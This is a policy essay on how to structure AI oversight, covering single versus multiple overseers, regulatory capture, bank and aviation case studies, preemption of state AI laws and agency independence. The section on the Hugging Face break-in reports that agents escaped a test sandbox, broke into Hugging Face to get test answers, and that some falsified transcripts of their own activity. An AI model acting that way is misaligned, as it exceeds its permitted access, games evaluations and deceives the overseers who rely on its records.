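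If three overseers must all agree, a developer has to capture all three to win approval, but a rival can block it by capturing one. If one approval is enough, the developer needs to capture only one, and more overseers give it more chances to find a weak one. If three of five overseers must approve, either side has to capture three. More overseers can therefore protect against both kinds of capture, but only if the legislature also raises the number of required approvals.

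Even then, the protection is weaker if one event can capture several overseers at once. Three agencies may answer to the same president, depend on the same legislative committee for money, or lose staff to the same few companies. Kurshan and colleagues note that financial firms rely heavily on a few outside suppliers for their models, which makes the whole industry more vulnerable to an attack. AI overseers would have a similar weakness if they all used one developer's models to help with evaluations.

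Having several overseers may still make a regime's quality steadier. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, found that the quality of managers varies more over time when authority to appoint them is more centralized. Similarly, a single head of AI oversight who chose all the senior staff could make the agency excellent or ruin it for years. A designer who cares most about avoiding the worst periods may accept somewhat lower average quality.

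The rule for combining decisions matters more than the number of overseers. With the original error rates and unrelated mistakes, going from three overseers to five under majority rule reduces false approvals from 10.4% to 5.8%. With only three overseers, reducing the number of required approvals from three to one increases false approvals from 0.8% to 48.8%. Polycentric oversight can resist industry capture if a release needs approval from several overseers with different evidence, staff and political masters. It makes capture easier if developers can choose the most lenient overseer, as some banks have done with their supervisors.

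A legislature could require all three overseers to approve a model that people can download, and let a court overturn a refusal unsupported by evidence. For a model that stays on the developer's servers, it could require only two approvals, provided that the overseers can withdraw permission later. The law should also make each overseer publish its decision, so that anyone can count the approvals and no single official can misreport the result.

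## The record of single and multiple overseers

AI oversight is too new for anyone to have properly compared single and multiple overseers, so most of the evidence comes from other fields. The best evidence comes from American banks, because a rule about who examines them created something close to an experiment.

### Two examiners for the same bank

Most American banks have a state charter, which gives them both a state and a federal supervisor. The federal supervisor is either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* explains that examiners visit each bank every 12 or 18 months, with the state and federal agencies taking turns. Both rate banks on the same scale, from 1 (sound) to 5 (close to failure).

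Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rotation to compare the examiners' leniency. Both examiners rated the same bank in turn, on a schedule set by law. Comparing ratings of different banks would have revealed little about leniency, since a state with favorable ratings might have healthier banks. The sample covered banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010.

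Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners then undid part of this by raising ratings more often. Under federal examiners, banks also reported more bad loans and lower profits. A change of examiner doesn't make a loan go bad, so the federal examiners were probably making banks admit their losses sooner.

Lenient ratings went along with worse results, although tougher ratings are not necessarily better. In their 2012 working paper, Agarwal and colleagues found more bank failures in states whose supervisors were more lenient than the federal ones. This doesn't prove that leniency caused the failures, because a weak local economy might both lead banks to fail and make supervisors lenient. In the 2013 version, they also found that a state's leniency toward a particular bank predicted later severe trouble at that bank.

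In a 2012 draft, Agarwal and colleagues thought industry capture explained some of the difference. In a draft a year later, they found no support for corruption as an explanation, including the "revolving door" of examiners hoping for jobs at banks. They pointed instead to state supervisors' concern for the local economy and to their smaller staffs and budgets. A state supervisor who is lenient with a local bank protects local jobs, while the FDIC's national insurance fund bears much of the cost if the bank fails.

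A state or country that hosts AI developers has a similar reason to be lenient, because it gets the jobs and taxes while the harm may fall elsewhere. But hosts aren't always lenient. California has 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), yet it has regulated them more strictly than the federal government has.

Federal examiners alone would probably have been stricter than the rotation, and state examiners alone more lenient. But when a legislature can't tell in advance which overseer will be lax, rotation keeps it from relying entirely on the lax one. Rotation also exposed the difference between the two groups of examiners. Because both examined the same banks, people could see that one was consistently more lenient without knowing any bank's true condition. An AI law could rotate two evaluators among developers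 for the same reason, although with so few frontier developers it might take years to tell leniency from chance.

### Banks that chose their overseer

State banks could not pick which examiner came next, but some larger institutions could change their main federal supervisor by changing their charter. One option was the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which oversaw savings and loan associations, or thrifts. Its funding came from fees paid by the institutions it supervised, so it lost revenue whenever a large one left.

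Countrywide, one of the largest American mortgage lenders, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) in March 2007. *The Washington Post* reported the following year that the agency had promised more flexible oversight of its mortgage lending. By January 2008, Countrywide was in such trouble that it agreed to sell itself to Bank of America. It had made many of its bad loans before it switched, so the OTS did not cause most of the damage. The case therefore shows that forum shopping happens more clearly than it shows how much harm forum shopping does.

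Washington Mutual was the largest institution that the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) oversaw, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Senate Subcommittee Holds Second Hearing on Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, and its fees made up more than a tenth of the agency's revenue. Between 2004 and 2008, OTS examiners found more than 500 serious deficiencies there. Senate investigators nevertheless concluded that the agency had not regulated the bank adequately and had long promoted the interests of the thrifts, according to The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision*. Washington Mutual's collapse in September 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history.

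Washington Mutual had a second overseer, since the FDIC insured its deposits and served as a back-up regulator. But to send in its own examiners, the FDIC needed the cooperation of the bank's primary regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). Senate investigators found that the OTS actively resisted the FDIC. In 2008, the FDIC wanted to lower the bank's rating, but the OTS did not agree until a week before the government closed the bank.

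John Reich, who had led the OTS, blamed the collapse on a run by depositors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WaMu failed because of run on bank, former regulatory chief says*. Depositors did withdraw billions in the final days, but the run doesn't explain why the agency did so little for five years about risky practices that examiners had identified as early as 2003. Congress later abolished the OTS.

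An AI law could put a back-up evaluator in the FDIC's position by requiring it to get the main overseer's permission to see a model. The main overseer would be most likely to refuse when it had the most to hide.

### One overseer that relied on the company

Giving a single overseer the final say prevents forum shopping, but the overseer may still let the company make decisions on its behalf. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is the only body that certifies new aircraft designs in the United States, and it delegates much of the checking to employees of the manufacturer, whom it calls authorized representatives. This eases the FAA's knowledge problem, since the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best, but it adds an incentive problem, since the manufacturer pays the people who act for the FAA.

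Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with new software that could push the plane's nose down in response to a single sensor. Faulty sensor readings set off the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

An 18-month investigation by Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and lack of openness, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). Business Jet Traveler describes several cases where Boeing's authorized representatives did not give the FAA information that could have made the plane safer. One representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass them on to the FAA.

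Another representative agreed to let Boeing delay fixing an alert that should have told pilots when two sensors disagreed. In *DeFazio, Larsen, and Stanton Seek Answers from FAA*, the leaders of the House Transportation Committee objected that Boeing had approved the delay in the FAA's name without facing any consequences. They did not consider the missing alert a safety problem in itself.

Dishonesty was only part of the failure. CBS News' *House panel blasts Boeing and FAA over fatal 737 Max crashes* reports that the investigators also found the plane was unsafe even though it met the FAA's existing standards. More independent inspectors applying the same standards might have approved it too.

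The FAA was not formally the only overseer, because foreign regulators had to approve the plane before their own airlines could fly it. But they relied heavily on the FAA's work under agreements meant to avoid duplication, so they repeated its mistake. They acted more independently after the second crash. China grounded the plane the next day, March 11, 2019, and the European Union followed on March 12. The FAA said that day that it saw no basis for a grounding, then ordered one on March 13. The European regulator then conducted its own review and cleared the plane two months after the FAA did.

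The foreign regulators therefore failed to catch the bad design but helped stop the flights. Stopping them required much less expertise, because anyone could see that two new planes had crashed in similar ways within five months. If national AI agencies accept one another's evaluations to save money, they may all approve the same dangerous model. They could limit this risk by sharing results only for minor updates and each running their own tests on major new models.

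### Small and large police forces

The best-known evidence for polycentric government concerns the police. In the 1960s and 1970s, many American reformers wanted to merge small-town police departments into larger ones, expecting better service at lower cost. Elinor Ostrom and her students at Indiana University tested that expectation.

In Indianapolis, Elinor Ostrom's team compared three suburbs with their own small police departments to three similar nearby neighborhoods served by the large city department. Residents of the suburbs reported being victims of fewer crimes and rated their police more highly. In Chicago, the team compared two poor, mostly Black suburbs that had only a few officers with similar neighborhoods inside the city. Ostrom recalled in her 2009 Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, that the suburbs' residents received about the same or better service, although the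 city spent as much as 14 times more policing its neighborhoods.

The team later studied 80 metropolitan areas. Ostrom said that in all this work they never found a large department that outperformed smaller ones serving similar neighborhoods across several measures. The researchers matched neighborhoods rather than assigning them at random, so people who chose to live in the suburbs may have differed in ways the team missed. But the results contradicted a widespread belief that overlapping departments must be wasteful.

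Small police departments handled patrols and emergency calls themselves but often relied on a larger agency for crime laboratories and training. Evaluating a frontier model is more like running a crime laboratory than patrolling, since it takes expensive equipment and rare specialists. The police studies are therefore a poor argument for giving every state its own AI testing center. They fit better with a system in which many local offices take complaints and investigate incidents but share one or two laboratories.

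The two fields also differ in what the public can observe. Residents know whether an officer came when they called, but an AI company's customers can't tell whether an evaluator missed a dangerous ability. And a bad police department mainly harms its own town, while a model that one lenient overseer approves can harm people anywhere.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, several AI overseers faced the same event under different laws. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model exploited an unknown flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging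 Face to get the answers to the test, apparently without any human telling them to.

According to LawAI, about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack, and some falsified the transcripts of their own activity. Hugging Face detected the break-in and went to the police before it knew who was responsible, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, and five days later OpenAI disclosed that its models had carried it out.

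California, New York and Illinois all require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" and define the term identically. Three of the four kinds of incident count only if somebody has been hurt or the damage is enormous. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought it unclear whether the break-in qualified, and California later said it did not.

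Under the European Union's AI Act, a reportable "serious incident" can include serious harm to property, and "property" seems to mean physical objects. The European Commission's guidelines also count serious cybersecurity breaches, as does the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that OpenAI has signed. OpenAI reported the break-in to the Commission's AI Office. The table compares the European rules with California's. It draws on LawAI, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) for the European deadlines and report contents, and the law firm Freshfields for the Californian deadlines.

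| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| A break-in that injures nobody | Counts if serious, on the Commission's reading | Counts only if it involves deception and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Contents | Timeline, harm, chain of events, root cause and corrective action | Date, why the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a short description |
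| Follow-up | Updates every four weeks and a final report | Optional |
| Models never released | Unclear | Covered if trained with more than 10^26 operations |

Three American states had reporting laws, but none covered this incident because all three had copied the same definition, with the same gap. The European rule covered the incident because different people had written it.

The European rule also has gaps. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a library of shared software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report of the incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may partly explain this. The unreleased model also played the main part in the Hugging Face attack, which might not have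 triggered the European reporting duty if GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, had not taken part.

The victim discovered the break-in without help from either law, and OpenAI published its own account. The European law has been more useful since then because it lets the AI Office demand answers. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model had broken into three other organizations, both gave the office documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Some lawyers argue, however, that the Act exempts research and so does not cover testing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked the two companies for further details, including the number of incidents. California's reporting law gives the state no power to order a technical investigation.

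The incident did push California to reconsider. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to propose a wider definition that would cover losses of control, and their report, which he released in November, recommends expanding incident reporting. LawAI would require developers to report events that anyone can recognize, such as a model getting around its developer's controls, whether or not anyone is hurt. That would suit a weak overseer, which could check whether such an event had happened without judging how much it raised the risk of catastrophe.

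### Should Washington replace the states?

Americans are arguing over whether states should keep making such rules. Congress can override state laws, which is called preemption. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, arguing that 50 sets of rules would make compliance harder, especially for start-ups. The privacy group EPIC has opposed every federal attempt at preemption since then and contends that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

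Congress could preempt state AI laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a federal framework that would do so for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Tech Times reports that labor unions and consumer advocates objected, and that House Democrats rejected the proposal within hours. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but acknowledges that a federal standard may follow.

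Supporters of preemption reasonably object to the cost of complying with separate state laws. A developer releases the same model in every state, so it may have to meet each state's definitions and deadlines. The strictest large state can also end up setting policy for people who never elected its legislature. Defenders of state laws answer that a single overseer may not do the job. California Governor Newsom's *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025) argues that sole federal control would in practice mean no safeguards. Newsom has a political interest in saying so, but the federal government has dropped its reporting requirement and Congress has not replaced it.

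The disagreement depends on how likely the federal overseer is to fail and how much of the resulting harm state oversight would prevent. Suppose, as an invented example, that state laws cost developers $200 million a year and a federal failure would lead to $10 billion of harm. If state oversight would prevent a fifth of that harm, it saves $2 billion whenever the federal overseer fails, so the laws are worth their cost if the yearly chance of failure is above 10%. But if the states miss nearly the same problems as the federal overseer and would prevent only 2% of the harm, they save $200 million per failure, and the laws would only break even if failure were certain every year.

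The differences that make state laws expensive to follow can therefore also make them useful, because identical laws leave the same gaps, as the Hugging Face case showed. Identical laws can still protect against a captured or lazy overseer, because a state attorney general may sue when federal officials won't. America's children's online privacy law, for example, sets national rules that both federal and state officials can enforce. An AI law could do the same for incident reports and published safety policies. To guard against ignorance as well, Congress could set minimum standards and let states add to them.

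Mortgage lending offers some evidence about the effects of removing a backup overseer. In 2004, the federal regulator of national banks exempted them from many state laws against predatory loans without imposing equally strict rules of its own. Ding, Quercia and colleagues (2012) compared national banks' loans with those of lenders still bound by the state laws, and found that the exemption was associated with more defaults in states with strong protections. A three-year freeze on state AI laws would carry the same risk if the federal audits that replaced them were weak.

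### One international body or many

Countries must also choose between one overseer and several, but they have no equivalent of Congress above them. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) examines the history of international regimes in fields such as trade and the environment for lessons about a world AI organization.

They found that a central body has more political weight and avoids the cost of many organizations doing the same work. Poorer countries benefit in particular, because they can't afford to send experts to dozens of separate negotiations. But a central body tends to be slow and brittle. It also has to choose between strict rules, which keep countries out, and lax rules, which achieve little.

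They view forum shopping more favorably than most writers on AI do. Countries can use it to escape strict rules, but they can also use it to get around a body that is stuck. In the 1990s, when United Nations talks that required consensus failed to produce a ban on landmines, supporters of a ban negotiated their own treaty, which most countries have since joined. The treaty has less effect on those that stayed out, including the United States, Russia and China.

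Cihon, Maas and Kemp concluded that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could help, but that locking in a bad one could be worse than fragmentation. They recommended watching whether the existing organizations coordinated on their own. That recommendation fits the robust approach well, although they did not use its terms. Their evidence consists of historical comparisons, which can show ways a world body might fail but not how likely each one is.

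Later tests of Ostrom's ideas mostly concern natural resources. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás (2010) reviewed 91 studies of the conditions that Ostrom thought helped communities manage forests, fisheries and water over the long term. They found good support for most of these conditions, which include monitoring, penalties that start small, and smaller organizations working within larger ones. But Baldwin, Thiel and colleagues (2024) identified long-term change as an important gap in empirical research on polycentric governance. This gap matters for AI because an oversight regime has to keep working as the technology changes.

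The people in the resource studies also depend on what they manage. Fishers who empty a lake lose their own income, so they have a reason to watch one another. The people an AI model might harm rarely have any way to monitor its developer.

### Where each design did better

A single overseer, or at least a national one, did better when a local overseer could enjoy the industry's benefits while its failures harmed others. Federal bank examiners were tougher than state ones largely for that reason. Centralization also makes sense for work that needs scarce experts and costly equipment, as the shared crime laboratories suggest. A single overseer did badly when it depended on the company for its knowledge, as the FAA did, and nobody else independently checked the same questions.

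Additional overseers helped when they could see the evidence and act on it without anyone's permission. Foreign aviation regulators could do both after the second crash, and the European AI Office could at least demand documents. The FDIC lacked free access to Washington Mutual, and the three American states had no rule that clearly covered the Hugging Face attack. Multiple overseers did the most harm when companies could choose the one they preferred.

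These cases are not a fair sample. Investigators wrote about Washington Mutual and the 737 MAX because both ended in disaster, while a lone regulator's correct decision to keep a plane on the ground would not lead to hearings. Only the bank study compared overseers on the same institutions under a schedule that neither side controlled. To get better evidence about AI, legislatures could have two overseers take turns evaluating the same developers and publish both sets of findings.

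## Appointing, funding and watching the overseer

However many overseers a legislature creates, it has to decide who runs them, who funds them and who checks their work. Developers and politicians can exploit a bad decision on any of these.

### How companies gain influence

Experts on AI policy mention other channels of industry capture more often than money or job offers. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about the United States. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten the capture of academic research, and nine the management of information. Seven each mentioned officials' deference to high-status people in the industry and influence over the media. If the experts are right, a ban on taking industry jobs would leave most of the influence in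 place, though these counts don't measure how much each channel changes policy.

Agenda-setting can happen in the open. Von Knebel describes a European Union expert group on AI ethics in which only four of the 52 members were ethicists. The group dropped proposed "red lines" on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens from its guidelines to produce what industry representatives called a "positive vision".

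The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues that AI safety rules are especially prone to capture. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors private governance of AI, thinks public alarm makes new rules easy to justify, while the technology's complexity makes officials depend on companies to write them. It adds that leading developers have a motive to influence the rules, since competition has cut the quality-adjusted price of generative AI by about 80% since 2023.

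The institute relies on the economist Bruce Yandle's account of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers benefited because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day. In the AI version, the Baptists are sincere safety advocates, and the bootleggers are large developers that support expensive rules because smaller rivals can't afford to comply.

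This account helps explain who supports a rule, but a rule that favors large companies may still be worth having. The account also covers only one direction of capture. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that overemphasized some goals.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators, despite fears that companies bury regulators in technical material. American agencies generally have to invite written comments before they issue a rule. The study covered 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than others did, and universities, governments and civil society groups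 cited significantly more research and law. However, the study measured what people sent, not what officials did with it, and some earlier studies it reviews found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules.

A rule can please developers without being the product of capture. Daniel Carpenter, who co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, and David Moss set a demanding standard for proving capture in their 2013 book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. Anyone who alleges it has to say what the public interest requires, show that policy moved away from it toward what the industry wanted, and show that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused much of the change. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, which makes regulation less useful than it could be, from strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than with no regulation. If a regime degrades gracefully, capture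 can make it less useful but can't make it worse for the public than no regulation.

Meeting this standard of proof for a new AI agency could take years. A legislature should insist on that standard before accusing anyone of serving the industry, but it can order a recheck of the agency's work on much weaker evidence.

### When politicians are the danger

Without any company's help, a politician can use an overseer to punish a critic or keep bad news quiet until after an election. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) blamed personality clashes between Anthropic and the administration for the June shutdown of Fable and Mythos. Relations got worse when the company enlisted a security expert whom the administration regarded as a "radical Democrat". A White House official said "our hands were tied". Within a week of signing the letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was leading talks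 at the G7 summit on expanding access to advanced AI, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). An official who both promotes and restricts the same products can easily compromise one task for the sake of the other.

Callander suggests protecting AI regulation from political pressure by giving it to an independent agency, but he accepts that this makes industry capture more likely. Independent officials still need information, allies and future jobs, and developers can offer all of these. A politician who controls the agency can overrule a captured official, but can also use the agency for his own purposes.

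Political control of an agency may not prevent industry influence over it. Callander notes that the cryptocurrency industry became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections. AI developers could similarly influence an agency by donating to the politicians who control it. One of his remedies is to keep the parts of the industry with the most money separate from those with the most jobs and public sympathy, so that no company has all three sources of political power.

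### A year at the American testing center

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models, had an unsettled 2026. It was originally the US AI Safety Institute, but the Trump administration had renamed it to shift the emphasis from safety to standards and innovation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

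In April, the department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director and replaced him within days. An official said the department had decided to go in a different direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a *Washington Post* report that the White House had realized Burns used to work for Anthropic.

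His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after about three months, and the administration did not disclose why, according to NDTV's *US AI Safety Agency Head Chris Fall Resigns After Three Months*. Arvind Raman, who had become head of the center's parent institute three weeks earlier, took over as acting director. The department told Axios it expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but the center still had none by early November.

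In October, the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information summarized in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). By then the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the center's leaders to report informally to a White House office. The AP story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), also reports that the center had stopped publishing its research and that in August Congress began asking why.

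Supporters of the new arrangement say it could bring more prominence and money to the center, which gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Critics worry that the White House could mute findings to please the technology industry, which would be both political misuse and industry capture. Nobody has shown that the White House changed or buried a finding.

Outsiders can't settle the argument while the center publishes nothing. A law could require it to publish every evaluation by a fixed deadline, apart from details that would help attackers. Such a law would have let people see whether the center's work suffered after the two directors left, though it would not have kept either of them in the job.

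### What protection against removal is left

Congress used to protect some regulators by forbidding the president to fire them without a good reason. The Supreme Court ended most of that protection in *Trump v. Slaughter*. In March 2025, President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, saying her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 that this restriction was unconstitutional and overruled a 1935 precedent that had allowed it.

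The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so officials who exercise that power must answer to him. Making binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing in federal court all count as executive power. A federal AI licensor would almost certainly exercise executive power, so the president could fire its leaders at will.

The Court did not define the limits of executive power. A body that only tests models developers submit voluntarily might not exercise it, but a body that can demand access to a model probably would. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) points out that the Court also left open whether the president can directly fire "inferior officers", the lower-ranking officials whom agency heads often appoint. States can still protect their own overseers from removal,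 because the ruling concerns the president's power over federal officials.

On the same day, the Court voted 5–4 to let Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook keep her job while her lawsuit continues, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The Congressional Research Service reads the decision as upholding protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the Fed's distinct history. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* says the Court ruled narrowly, finding that the administration had not let Cook argue her case. A new AI agency would have no comparable history to rely on.

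The ruling has some advantages for a designer who expects bad overseers. A rule that protects an honest regulator from removal also protects an incompetent or captured one. The majority added that officials independent of the president often become more subservient to Congress. But a president can now fire an honest evaluator for an unwelcome finding that voters may never hear about.

Congress can still require Senate approval of appointments and a quorum or supermajority for decisions. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules could slow an agency or stop it from acting.

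Suppose an AI commission has five members, three of them from the president's party, and needs four votes to act. The president's allies can't punish a developer without support from at least one opposition member. But if the president fires both opposition members, the remaining three can't act. That would block all new models if each one needs a license, and end oversight if models can be released unless the commission objects. The four-vote rule protects developers from misuse of the commission's powers, but the public also needs a fallback in case the commission stops working.

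### Terms, money and careers

Fixed terms are useful even where a president can end them early, because they force a new appointment at a known date. Staggered terms can stop one politician from filling every seat at once if the law also protects members from removal. An official limited to a single long term doesn't have to worry about reappointment, but she may worry about her next employer.

An overseer that depends on fees from particular companies has a reason to keep them happy, as the Office of Thrift Supervision did with Washington Mutual. Drug company fees fund much of the FDA's reviewing, and von Knebel associates this with faster approvals but also more drugs withdrawn later for safety reasons. The link doesn't prove that the fees caused the withdrawals. Annual appropriations avoid dependence on companies, but they let politicians cut the overseer's budget after an embarrassing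 report.

A levy fixed by statute would reduce both kinds of pressure. If frontier developers together earned $100 billion a year, a levy of 0.1% would raise $100 million, ten times the American center's budget. No developer could avoid it by switching overseers. A percentage does give the overseer a small stake in the industry's growth, so the legislature could instead set a total and divide it among the developers.

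The evidence on regulators who leave for industry jobs is mixed. Von Knebel cites studies suggesting that companies often prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average, perhaps because toughness shows competence. Other evidence suggests that commissioners who later work for the industry become more supportive of it during their final year in office. A law could therefore require a second official to review the approvals that a departing official signed in her last year, which would be much less burdensome than barring her from the industry.

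Cooling-off periods, which stop officials from joining the industry for a time after they leave, can make recruitment very difficult. Suppose an engineer could earn $1 million a year at a developer, but only $250,000 in the best job open to her during the ban. A two-year ban would cost her $1.5 million, on top of the pay she gave up while working for the government. The government could pay former officials during the ban, but paying ten of them $500,000 a year for two years would cost $10 million, as much as the center's annual budget. A legislature might reserve long bans for the few people who make final decisions.

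The law also needs to specify in advance which past jobs disqualify a candidate. There are good reasons to keep a former Anthropic researcher from judging Anthropic's models. But if the *Washington Post* report is accurate, the White House rejected Burns for having worked at one particular company, without applying a general rule about conflicts of interest.

### Reasons, courts and expiry dates

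In Peru, the communications and energy regulators publish a table with their final decisions, listing the comments they received and their reasons for accepting or rejecting each one. An AI overseer could do the same for developers' requests, including those made in private meetings. Officials who didn't understand the subject would have trouble writing convincing explanations, and corrupt officials would have to make up reasons. But explanations can become a formality. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 American rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. The study's author thinks agencies cite comments partly to prepare for lawsuits.

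The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies, so courts can still enforce those procedures. Courts are less help when an overseer does nothing, because American judges rarely order an agency to enforce a law if Congress left enforcement to the agency's discretion. A legislature can make neglect easier to challenge by setting specific duties and deadlines, such as a requirement to publish a report within 60 days.

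Expiry dates let a legislature remove a bad overseer by doing nothing, but developers that have grown more powerful since the law passed may be able to block its renewal. Expiry dates therefore suit powers that officials can easily abuse, such as emergency suspension of a model. Basic reporting and publication duties do less harm under a bad overseer and could be permanent.

Detailed procedures can also help a bad government that inherits them. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) models governments that use AI to make administrative decisions. In the model, a government sets up safeguards, then adopts AI along with standard checks meant to keep its decisions lawful. A successor inherits the system and may want to abuse it.

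Automated checks make blatant violations easy to detect. Once they have deterred these violations, making the checks more uniform and easier to audit can increase the danger, because a dishonest successor can learn exactly what will pass. In an ordinary bureaucracy, an official who wanted to harass political opponents would have to persuade many colleagues to go along, but with automated review she could revise her justification until the software accepted it. Later governments may also find the system hard to dismantle.

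An AI overseer that automated its own reviews could have the problem Peterson's paper describes, although the paper isn't about overseeing developers. An official with a grudge might redraft an order against a developer until the automated review approved it. The overseer could make this harder by saving every draft and showing them all to an outside reviewer. Peterson's result comes from a formal model, so it shows how such abuse could work, but not how common it is. The result also gives little reason to prefer broad discretion, since an official who has it can act on a grudge without finding a loophole.

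### Patrols, alarms and insiders

In 1984, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways a legislature can watch an agency. In "police patrol" oversight, the legislature inspects a sample of the agency's work on its own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups ways to find out what the agency is doing and complain about it. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer fire alarms, which take less of their time and direct their attention to problems voters care about.

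A legislature that relies on fire alarms (complaints from outside parties) learns of a problem only when somebody notices the harm. Complaints about an AI overseer, like appeals against a licensor, will come mostly from developers whose models it refused, so the legislature will hear mostly that the overseer is too strict. To find out where the overseer is too lenient, the legislature needs patrols, which are regular checks of the overseer's decisions.

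Public-interest groups can partly correct the imbalance. In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed making such groups a third party in regulation, which they called tripartism. A group would see all the information the regulator sees, sit in on its negotiations with the company, and have the same right to go to court as the regulator. A company that had captured the regulator would also have to win over the group. Because a company could capture the group too, Ayres and Braithwaite wanted other groups to be able to compete for the role.

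In AI, full access would spread secrets that could help someone steal a model. A legislature could instead give only a few cleared representatives access to the evidence and let the group sue over missed duties. The group would also need money that doesn't come from developers. Canada's energy regulator, for example, pays nonprofit groups and individuals to prepare evidence and take part in hearings. A group's interests may still differ from the public's. One that raises money by warning of disaster might oppose every approval.

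Employees can report problems that neither inspectors nor outside groups would find. The 2014 revelations about the New York Fed came from Carmen Segarra, a former examiner who had secretly recorded meetings with colleagues and superiors. The New York Fed had dismissed her in 2012 and denied her allegations. An AI law should protect the overseer's employees as well as developers' employees, and let the overseer's employees report to somebody outside the agency. The former officials who described the American center to the AP asked for anonymity to protect current staff, which suggests they did not trust the existing protections.

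### How New York City enforced its hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring software to publish an independent bias audit every year and tell applicants about the software, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audited the department's enforcement.

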